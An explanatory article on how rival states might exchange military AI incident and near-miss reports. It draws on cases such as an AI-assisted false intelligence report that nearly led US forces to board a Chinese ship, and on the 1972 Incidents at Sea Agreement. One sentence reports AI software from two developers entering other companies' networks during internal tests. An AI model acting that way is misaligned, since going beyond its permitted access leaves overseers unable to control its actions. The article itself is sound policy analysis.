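# Exchanging Military AI Incident and Near-Miss Reports Between Rival States

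## What would rival states be exchanging?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to steer vehicles, pick out targets and advise commanders, and some of these systems will fail. When one fails near a rival's forces, the rival may mistake the failure for an attack. Researchers and governments have therefore asked whether hostile states could tell each other about such failures, much as the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 to tell each other about dangerous encounters at sea. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. What states would report through such a channel depends on what counts as an incident and what the sender wants the message to achieve.

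Suppose State A keeps an uncrewed patrol boat near a reef that State B also claims. One night the boat's software misclassifies one of B's patrol vessels as an approaching attack craft, and the boat opens fire, wounding two of B's sailors. A's commander had sent the boat to watch the reef and did not want to shoot at anyone.

That is an **incident**, an event in which a military AI system, or people relying on one, did something unintended that caused harm or a confrontation. It is also an **unintended engagement**, a narrower term for force used against a target that the responsible commander did not mean to attack. If a surveillance drone strayed over B's border and B sent up fighters in response, that would be an incident but not an unintended engagement.

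If instead an officer ashore sees B's flag on the video feed and cancels the shot with two seconds to spare, the event is a **near miss**, the same kind of event stopped by a person, a safeguard or luck before harm was done. If the boat fires, loses its radio link and keeps looking for targets while the officer sends recall orders that never arrive, that is **loss of control**, a state in which operators cannot direct, correct or stop a system that is still acting. Loss of control need not end badly, since a boat out of contact for an hour might just hold its course, but nobody ashore can know that at the time.

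These definitions depend on what the commander intended, so they do not require a software fault. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explain that an autonomous system can follow its programming exactly and still do something its commander would not have wanted from a human in the same situation. A rule that covered only malfunctions would exclude those cases, as well as cases where a gunner fires because a decision aid has wrongly marked a ship as hostile.

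### Alerts and safety reports

A could now send B two quite different messages, which discussions of "incident sharing" often conflate. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop held that year by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, lists crisis hotlines and incident sharing as separate measures. A hotline helps a government work out who or what was responsible for an escalation, while sharing incidents, including near misses, makes new accidents less likely.

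An **alert** tells a rival, within minutes or hours, that an event under way or just past was not intended. A **safety report** is a later account of what happened and why, sent so that others can avoid the same failure. The two might look like this for the boat at the reef.

| | Alert | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop B from retaliating now | Prevent the next failure |
| Sender | A duty officer at A's command centre, with authority to speak for the state | The office that investigated, through A's defence ministry |
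| Recipient | B's duty officer, who can reach whoever decides on a response | B's engineers, testers and operators |
| Timing | Minutes to hours | Weeks to months |
| Minimum content | Which craft, where and when; that nobody ordered the shot; whether the boat is still acting, and what A is doing to stop it | The boat's task, the conditions in which it failed, what it did, which safeguards worked or didn't, and the remedy |

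An alert and a safety report contain mostly different information. An alert needs the place and time so that B can match it to what its own crew is radioing in, but it can omit the cause, which A won't know yet. A safety report is useless without the cause, but it can often omit the place, date and unit. If A has lost control of its boat, the alert must also warn B to keep clear, and may have to say that A won't treat it as an attack if B sinks the boat.

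*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries and sorts reporting systems along seven dimensions, including the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, whether the risk has turned into harm, and whether reporters stay anonymous. Alerts and safety reports differ on most of these. For example, a safety report may be possible only if its source is hidden, whereas an alert has to identify its source to calm anyone.

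Still, *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state which has already disclosed a weakness in a system will be easier to believe when it later blames an incident on a malfunction. If A had told B in the spring that its boats misread low hulls in heavy rain, B would have some reason to accept A's explanation in the autumn. This argument is plausible but untested, and it depends on A having disclosed the weakness before it needed to.

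### Encounters and internal failures

The shooting at the reef is an encounter between two forces. B has radar tracks, damage to its hull and two wounded sailors, so A reveals very little by admitting that the shooting happened, but B doesn't know why it happened. A has the boat's logs and knows what its commander ordered, while B knows what the boat did, so neither can reconstruct the whole event alone.

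The same software might also fail inside A's own force, marking a friendly tug as hostile on a test range before a safety officer shuts the system down. B would not hear of it, so, unlike after an encounter, there would be no injured or angry party on the other side to ask for an answer or complain of A's silence. B would learn from a report that the system exists, that A is testing it against ships, and that it has a weakness.

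Most near misses probably belong with the internal failures, even many that happen in full view of the rival. In the version of the story where the officer ashore cancels the shot, B's crew was within range but saw only a grey boat keeping its distance. The other side would usually have noticed the harm, but in a near miss no harm occurs. If a classifier guesses wrong and is corrected in time, the error is recorded only in A's logs. The rival can see some near misses, such as a drone that passes a few metres from a cockpit or a warning shot that falls short.

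*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in civilian AI, which it calls detection asymmetry. For most types of AI incident, the developer is almost the only party able to see the danger before it causes harm, and has the least incentive to report it. The paper takes this as an argument for mandatory reporting. No authority exists that could impose this on rival states, and their secrecy is often deliberate. The most instructive events, in which a safeguard held and somebody can explain why, are therefore also the hardest to share.

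### Why rivals might talk at all

Alerts and safety reports are both **confidence-building measures**, usually voluntary steps, such as notifications or regular meetings, that make rivals' conduct easier to interpret. They differ from arms control, in which states agree to give up weapons or certain uses of them. The idea grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, and the 1975 Helsinki conference on European security formalized the concept. The CNAS paper uses the scholar Marie-France Desjardins's list of four areas: sharing information and communicating, allowing inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. Exchanging incident reports falls under the first.

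Such measures appeal to rivals because, as Shoker and colleagues wrote in 2024, they need little initial trust, have no legal force, and can be revoked to protest against the other state's behaviour. The ability to revoke them is also a weakness, since either side may close a channel during the very crisis it was built for. Some channels have stayed open, however. For example, Russia continued to notify the United States of missile launches through the two countries' risk reduction centres after it invaded Ukraine.

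Accidents between armed forces are much older than AI, and human crews also fire on the wrong ship. Horowitz and Scharre concede this at several points. Their example of forces that leaders could not call off in time is the Battle of New Orleans, fought after the peace treaty because news of it travelled slowly. AI makes several old difficulties worse at the same time.

Speed limits what an alert can do. Chinese writers have imagined a battlefield "singularity", and American writers "hyperwar", in which combat moves faster than people can follow. Even in a small clash at the reef, if B's vessel carries a gun that returns fire automatically, the first exchange of fire will be over before anyone in A's command centre has picked up a telephone, and an alert can only prevent a second one.

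Systems that learn from data are also hard to predict. They can do well in trials and then fail abruptly when conditions change, and the CNAS paper notes that commanders cannot foresee every situation a forward-deployed system will meet. Two such systems facing each other are even harder to predict. In financial markets, fairly simple algorithms have already interacted in complex ways that surprised people.

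B may also doubt whether a human intended the act, and an alert is meant to address that doubt. When A's autonomous boat fires, B has to decide whether A's leaders were sending a signal or A's software made a mistake, and the boat may behave identically in both cases. With a crewed ship, B can at least hail the captain. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, likewise describes how malfunctions in systems that lack robustness can lead to miscalculation and escalation between states.

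Rival states have reason to exchange reports because each could be harmed by the other's malfunctions. Each side's sailors are exposed to errors by the other's classifier. Both states want the other's systems to make fewer mistakes and, when one does make a mistake, to know that it wasn't an attack. Neither has to like or trust the other to want those things. During the Cold War, the superpowers accepted that war might come but still shared an interest in avoiding an accidental one.

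Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge an objection: a state that helps a rival test its AI better may also help it field better weapons. If B learns from A's report how to repair its own classifier, B's boats will be less likely to shoot A's sailors by mistake, but also more likely to hit them on purpose. Whether an accident-prone rival is worse than a competent one presumably depends on the system and on how near the two sides are to war. The objection applies far more to safety reports than to alerts, because an alert doesn't help the rival repair its system. A state could therefore coherently want a good hotline for alerts while refusing to share any safety lessons.

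Both governments also have to recognise the shared interest. According to the CNAS paper, confidence-building in cyberspace has struggled because the major powers have no clearly shared interests there. Shoker and colleagues record that participants in the 2023 workshop left open what qualifies as an incident, why anyone would join, and how to ensure the reports are accurate.

### What civilian reporting rules leave out

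Civilian regulators have been working on AI incident reporting for several years, but their most important rules do not cover military systems. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of entity carries out those activities. The 2026 amendments left this exclusion in place. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* justifies it by the EU treaties and by the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells an image-recognition system to ports and to a navy remains subject to the Act for the ports' use, but not for the navy's purely military use.

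Even without the exclusion, the Act would give rivals little to exchange. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities or the EU's AI Office rather than to other governments. The wider rules for high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Gomez and colleagues found that both the EU Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI models, in most cases require a report only after harm has occurred, and that no binding AI framework requires near-miss reporting.

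The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, takes a different approach. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. The paper does not exclude military events and leaves each jurisdiction to decide what to cover. Under its definitions, the shooting at the reef is an incident and the cancelled shot is a hazard.

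This definition fits weapons poorly because it counts harm whether or not anyone intended it. A missile that uses AI to hit exactly what its commander aimed at also injures people, so on a plain reading every successful strike with one would be an AI incident. Rival states have no use for reports of those strikes. A military definition therefore has to identify incidents by whether the outcome was unintended, rather than by harm, as the civilian definition does.

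The OECD's reporting form doesn't exclude military incidents either. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and includes "national defense and border security" in a list of critical functions. The system's level of autonomy is an optional field, though B's admiral might ask about it first. The framework doesn't require anyone to report. When it appeared, the OECD's incident monitor drew its cases from news media, which would cover the shooting at the reef but almost certainly miss the cancelled shot.

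Gomez and colleagues show the effect of this gap. They designed an escalation procedure to decide which AI incidents call for an international response, and applied it to ten cases. One concerned Lavender and The Gospel, AI systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify targets. The procedure has no military exclusion of its own but follows the exclusions in existing regulation, so they ruled the case out at the second of eight criteria, before assessing the harm.

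## What has already gone wrong, and who was told?

Armed forces have already had near misses, unintended engagements and what look like losses of control with automated systems. There is no public record of any government in the cases below explaining the cause to a rival. Rivals read about the cause in the press, or in inquiries that governments wrote for their own citizens or for an ally.

### The Chinese ship

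In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst in US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. This second step may have mattered as much as the first, because officers who would have doubted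 a chatbot's answer on a screen received it in a format they were used to trusting, apparently with nothing to show where the claim had come from.

Ornedo (2026) writes in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the difference is small because the internal tools are mostly copies of the commercial ones.

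The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air, according to CNN's account, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints at length. Just before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and found the error about the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

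This was a near miss, but it differed from the incident at the reef, where the boat fired at a vessel that its commander did not want to attack. Here the commanders did want to board the ship, because they believed something false about it. If the boarding had gone ahead, nobody in Washington would have known to alert Beijing until the boarding party opened the hold. A state can't send an alert before it discovers its own error, and an intelligence error can take much longer to discover than a boat firing without orders.

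One source's claim to CNN that the report "almost started a war" may be too strong. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, and inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. Washington refused to apologise and Beijing was furious, but nobody fired a shot. No chatbot was involved, so human analysts can make this kind of error too. But that search took place in port, in peacetime and with China's consent. An armed boarding at sea during a war would have been much more dangerous, and even the milder outcome *The Maritime Executive* forecast, a serious diplomatic incident, seems bad enough.

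All of this comes from four people whom CNN did not name. The many articles that followed retell CNN's and add almost no independent evidence. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose account The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official told Ornedo only that the military doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. The Pentagon has therefore neither confirmed nor denied the story, and because it has a blanket policy of not commenting, its silence is little evidence either way.

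Three Democratic senators then asked for an investigation, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter asks the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to the case. Two of the three are Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. The executive branch is supposed to keep people in those posts informed, yet the senators cited "a public report" for the ship. They may have known more and been unable to say so. If they didn't, Congress and Beijing learned of the near miss on the same day, months after it happened.

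There is no public sign that Beijing heard about the episode any earlier. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*, took the facts of the episode from CNN and quoted two Chinese analysts but no official. Its tone was surprisingly mild for an article about a plan to board a Chinese ship. Shen Yi of Fudan University argued in the article that the two countries could cooperate on preventing such crises without sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

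If CNN's sources are right, China has learned from the leak that American analysts were running intercepted intelligence through a chatbot, that the United States held intelligence bearing on a Chinese ship's manifest, and that one analyst's report was enough to launch aircraft. The lesson that might help China avoid the same mistake is much less sensitive. Roughly, AI-generated claims should be labeled when they enter an intelligence report, and someone should check them against the original material before forces move. A safety report could have conveyed that without identifying the ship, the command or the intercepts.

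### Air defences that fired on their own side

In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down allied aircraft after it classified them wrongly and people with very little time believed it. The shootdowns predate modern AI, and the Patriot sorted radar tracks by rules that engineers had written rather than learning from data. However, people have similar worries about newer systems, and the official inquiries into the shootdowns are unusually informative.

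Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado jet flew back towards its base. The Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they took to be self-defence, killing both airmen. An American F-16 pilot later fired at what seemed to be a hostile radar and hit a Patriot battery, though nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

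No safeguard prevented either shootdown. The second came ten days after the first, even though everyone involved was on the same side and wanted the problem fixed. That should lower expectations of how quickly a safety report between rivals could lead to changes.

In May 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the shooting down of an RAF Tornado by a US Patriot battery. The board found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, that the crew's training focused too much on generic threats, and that the battery was short of communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. It also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. In early 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review. The panel said that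 the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews were trained to trust the software, and it recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

Those documents were meant for the British and American public and armed forces, but anyone could read them, including states that might one day fly against a Patriot. They showed that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile and that its crew was likely to accept the mistake. Both governments published them anyway. Men had died on an ally's aircraft, and Britain could hold its own inquiry and ask questions that the US government could hardly ignore.

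Two decades later an American warship made a similar mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, in the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group in the Red Sea, mistook American F/A-18 fighters for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the cruiser fired two missiles at two jets within about a minute, hitting the first and missing the second. The two aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. In the second, one of the crew had a hand on the ejection handle as the missile approached. Accounts of the same inquiry differ widely on how close it came. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet according to Defense-Aerospace, but within a few feet according to RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown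 In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain*. The *Gettysburg* also misidentified a third jet but did not fire at it.

So in a single night there were two unintended engagements, one of which destroyed an aircraft, and one near miss. If the first missile had also missed, outsiders might never have heard of any of the three incidents.

The strike group's legal officer was the first person outside the cruiser *Gettysburg* to see that something was badly wrong. The officer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on a contact that others had treated as an incoming missile. Then a voice said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the Navy's investigation as finding that the battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the strike group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. By then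 the *Gettysburg* had already fired both missiles, so the delay seems to have done no further damage. But it happened even though these people were hearing their own pilots on their own radio. Alerting a rival would require the same recognition, then approval from someone entitled to speak for the state, and probably a translator.

The Navy released its investigation report about a year later, along with reports on two more lost fighters and a collision with a merchant ship during the *Truman*'s deployment, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The investigators found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's combat systems, including poor tracking, failed identification and misaligned data networks. They also blamed fatigue and the months the cruiser and the carrier had spent operating apart. They concluded that the decision to shoot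 was wrong given all the information available at the time, which puts a good part of the responsibility on people. The Navy had already relieved the ship's commander in January 2025.

None of this involved modern AI either, as far as the accounts show. But the published account is one of the most detailed any navy has released of automated and human identification failing together, and China's navy can read it. The Navy evidently accepted that. It had publicly announced the loss of a jet to apparent friendly fire, and it owed its aviators an explanation.

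### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School for girls in Minab, Iran. It reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in July that, if those figures were right, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

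AI's role is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that a human makes the final decision and that he doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

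The *Los Angeles Times* gives the most specific account of the cause, which The Decoder summarises in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Investigators identified two central failures. The military missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and the systems that should have passed such information along did not communicate with each other.

These findings have more than one possible explanation. If an old record listed the building as military and nobody saw the note, the strike could have happened without AI, as such strikes have before. AI may still have made the error more likely by speeding up targeting. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half. Many teams work in parallel, so that figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, but it does suggest there was little time to follow up on a stray note. Or AI may have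 played a more direct role, such as ranking the building as a target based on outdated data. The senators who wrote about the Chinese ship also cited public reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in Minab, but IANS points out that their material does not independently establish this.

The disagreement matters for the remedy. People who blame the AI will want slower targeting and more human checks, while those who blame the disconnected systems may want more AI, to find the note next time. The Decoder reports that AI is supposed to close the gaps that the investigation exposed. A safety report on Minab would have to settle the cause before anyone could learn from it.

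Nobody caught the error beforehand, although the analyst's note shows that at least one person had the right information. Iran knew almost at once what had happened, because it had the ruins and the dead, but it did not have the target record, the note or the orders. Though the scale here was terrible, encounters between two forces usually divide knowledge in this way.

Only parts of the Pentagon's investigation have become public. On 13 July, members of the U.S. Senate demanded that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, give Congress the complete, unredacted investigation and a concrete plan. By 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to Newsweek. Iranian officials who wanted to know why the school had been hit therefore had to rely on American newspapers. They could learn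 from these that old entries remain in American targeting data and that warnings get lost between systems, but not whether the United States had fixed either problem.

### Failures in trials and over the front line

Smaller failures in trials would normally stay inside the force. Some became public in August 2025, when Reuters described mishaps with uncrewed boats that the US Navy was testing. In a July trial off California, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it from the side, rode up over its deck and dropped back into the water. Some weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the crewed support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water.

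Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. The Pentagon unit that ran the contract for some of that software paused the contract. Any technical record the Navy made went to the Navy and its contractors, and the public learned of the collision because someone gave Reuters the video.

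The Navy wants such boats largely for a possible war over Taiwan, so Chinese planners were surely interested in the story. They could learn from it that two American manufacturers' boats could not yet operate safely side by side, and roughly where the fault lay, but not what the engineers changed afterwards. As with most internal failures, the Navy had no reason to tell China about it, and China would have had little use for a warning about boats that were then far from its coast.

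On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth drone, over eastern Ukraine. Observers mostly guessed that the operators had lost control of the drone and that the fighter destroyed it to keep Ukraine from capturing it intact. Moscow offered no explanation. Even if the guess is right, a broken radio link could have caused the loss of control without any fault in the drone's software. The wreckage fell on territory that Ukraine held, and Ukrainian specialists took it apart. They could learn what the drone was made of, including its Western electronics, but probably not why its operators had lost control, if they had.

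Civilian developers have also lost control of systems. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that their software had entered other companies' networks during internal tests.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

It helps to separate how outsiders learned that each event had happened from how they learned why.

| Case | That it happened | Why it happened |
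|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | CNN, from anonymous sources, months later | The same article |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Almost at once, from the lost aircraft | Official findings in 2004 and 2005 |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Official announcement, almost at once | Navy report about a year later |
| Minab school, 2026 | At once, from the strike itself | Press reports; official findings unpublished by late November |
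| US drone boats, 2025 | Press, within weeks | The same press reports |
| Russian S-70, 2024 | At once, from video and wreckage | No official explanation |

The public learned quickly about incidents that left a wreck or a body, but had to wait to learn the cause. If an incident left neither, the public learned about it and its cause only through a leak. Governments published a full account of the cause in only two cases, both friendly fire incidents in which the victims were their own aircrew or an ally's. No government in this set of cases gave a comparable account to an enemy, or to a rival it was not at war with, such as China.

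Press reports are a poor substitute for an official channel. The story about the Chinese ship came out far too late to serve as an alert, and Beijing still has no official confirmation or denial of it. Press reports also reveal details that a careful official would have left out. A state that keeps quiet about a near miss is relying on nobody leaking it. Most near misses probably don't leak, which is one reason states normally stay silent.

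Public cases do not show how reliable AI-assisted reports are. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, but no count is public. The senators asked the inspectors general whether there had been other significant, undisclosed failures in AI-enabled targeting. The one publicly known near miss with China could therefore be one of two or one of fifty. Outsiders also don't know how many AI-assisted reports were correct, so even a complete list of errors would not give an error rate.

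The sample overrepresents events that caused visible harm, and therefore events in which every safeguard failed. These cases reveal much more about how people come to trust a wrong classification than about how they catch one. In the case of the Chinese ship, an official looked again at the report when aircraft were already in the air. It is unclear from the public accounts whether a rule prompted this or somebody just had a bad feeling. Knowing which would be more useful to another navy than the rest of the story.

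Governments may not have records of some of the missing cases either. CNN reports that different parts of the US military use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking what the tools produce. An analyst's error could therefore easily be corrected informally and never reported. The senators complain that the Pentagon's current AI strategy treats governance requirements as obstacles to faster adoption. If they are right, the United States may have trouble collecting reports of its own near misses, let alone sharing them with China.

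The sample also leans heavily towards the United States, where inspectors general, opposition senators and officials who talk to reporters help make failures public, so it doesn't show that American systems are the worst. China is also developing uncrewed boats and AI decision aids, but no comparable case from its forces appears here. Its boats may have collided as often as the American ones or hardly ever, and an American commander who meets one at sea has no public record to judge it by.

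## How did the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement get rival navies to report incidents?

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships met almost every day, and their officers could see when the other side came too close but had no good way to complain. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for these meetings and gave each navy a way to report breaches to the other. As far as published accounts show, most reports were complaints from the navy that felt endangered. Navies only occasionally admitted their own faults, which an AI incident channel would need states to do.

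*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes nearly a decade of low passes by aircraft, mock attacks and "shouldering", in which one ship deliberately bumps another. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* as it tried to keep them away from an aircraft carrier's flight operations. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another close pass of the carrier USS *Essex*, killing the bomber's whole crew.

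In November 1970, Moscow accepted Washington's proposal for talks. Naval staffs negotiated the agreement. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, they needed only two nine-day sessions because they kept the discussion practical and away from political attention. They mainly disagreed about whether the agreement should state how close a ship or aircraft could come, as the Soviets wanted, or set general rules of conduct, as the US Navy wanted. The historian Moss, in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, writes that the deal was possible only because the Soviets gave way on distance, with a promise that the two sides could return to the issue. They still hadn't settled it 45 years later.

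### Rules, signals and the attaché

Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, four years to the day after the bomber crashed. Most of the text sets rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other. Ships must keep well clear of one another and must not hinder a formation or a ship launching aircraft. A ship watching the other navy must stay far enough away not to risk a collision. Neither side may simulate an attack, launch an object towards a passing ship or shine lights at its bridge. Pilots must approach with caution, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

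Each side must also tell the other what it is about to do. Ships must use standard or mutually agreed signals to show their "operations and intentions" (European Leadership Network, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, 2016). The two navies worked out a special set of these signals during the agreement's first year. They also broadcast warnings of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test, usually three to five days ahead.

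After an incident, the navies exchange information through their naval attachés, officers posted to their embassies in each other's capitals. The US Navy, for example, takes a complaint to the Soviet (now Russian) attaché in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists lists this exchange among the agreement's main provisions, along with a yearly meeting to review the agreement. The two countries take turns hosting the meeting.

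Reporting through the attaché is too slow for an alert, because the attaché hears about an incident only after the report has gone up one navy's chain of command. Signals between ships partly serve as alerts on the spot. A complaint must establish which ship did what, where and when, but it doesn't have to explain why, which a safety report would need to do.

The first review took place in Washington in May 1973. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his officers beforehand to show no interest in Soviet secrets, to admit to themselves that the Russians might be right about some things, and to be completely honest. An airline had left the Soviet delegation's luggage in New York, but when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely replied that the Americans hadn't finished searching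 it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

The meeting also produced a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships.

### How one complaint travelled

In the spring of 1980, the US Navy sent the landing ship USS *Harlan County* to the Barents Sea, north of Russia, to watch Soviet forces practise hunting submarines. The timing was bad because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan a few months earlier, and the exercise concerned the waters where the Soviet Union hid its missile submarines. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes what happened next.

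The Americans counted six breaches of the agreement by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed on 20 and 26 April, so the protest did not immediately stop the behaviour.

Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, then considered postponing the yearly review, due to open in Moscow on 12 May. A vice admiral asked the Pentagon's civilian leadership to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued that a postponement might let the Soviets claim that Washington had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. He also argued that the review existed so that a navy could seek redress for breaches like these. Cifrino won the argument, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow to raise the *Harlan County*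 incident.

The Americans turned down the lavish outings that had come with earlier meetings, which annoyed their hosts. The Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

Winkler does not describe what evidence the two delegations presented or how the Soviets responded. The US Navy's later practice gives some idea of the American evidence. The Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) covers the imagery reports that commands file after encounters with Russian ships and aircraft. Regional commands must check each encounter against the agreement's rules and submit details of any breach within 15 days. Headquarters then evaluates the cases before the yearly consultations.

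That message, sent on 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, said that commands were reporting too few incidents and that gaps in the record weaken the American position at the consultations. The agreement thus gives each navy a selfish motive to record the other navy's misconduct, but not its own, because a delegation with few recorded incidents has little to set against the other side's complaints.

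### Did incidents become rarer?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from one hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement. The figure comes from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and Pedrozo does not say who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, which covers 1945 to 2016, lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to a review by Bogart. At a hundred incidents a year, there would have been that many in two and a half years, so the two counts must use very different definitions.

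Even a well-documented fall in incidents would not show that the agreement caused it. The two governments signed it at the height of a thaw in relations, when both had reason to restrain their captains anyway. According to Moss, Winkler blames the earlier incidents on the Soviet naval build-up and on the American war in Vietnam, which brought the two fleets close together. American involvement in that war was ending just as the agreement began. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, mentions "several benign years" before changes in American policy brought the fleets into closer contact again. A fair comparison would use the number of incidents per encounter, which nobody seems to have calculated.

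Counts also depend on how diligently officers report. In its 2022 message, the Navy instructs commands to report an event as a breach when in doubt. If they obeyed, the American count probably rose that year regardless of what the Russians did.

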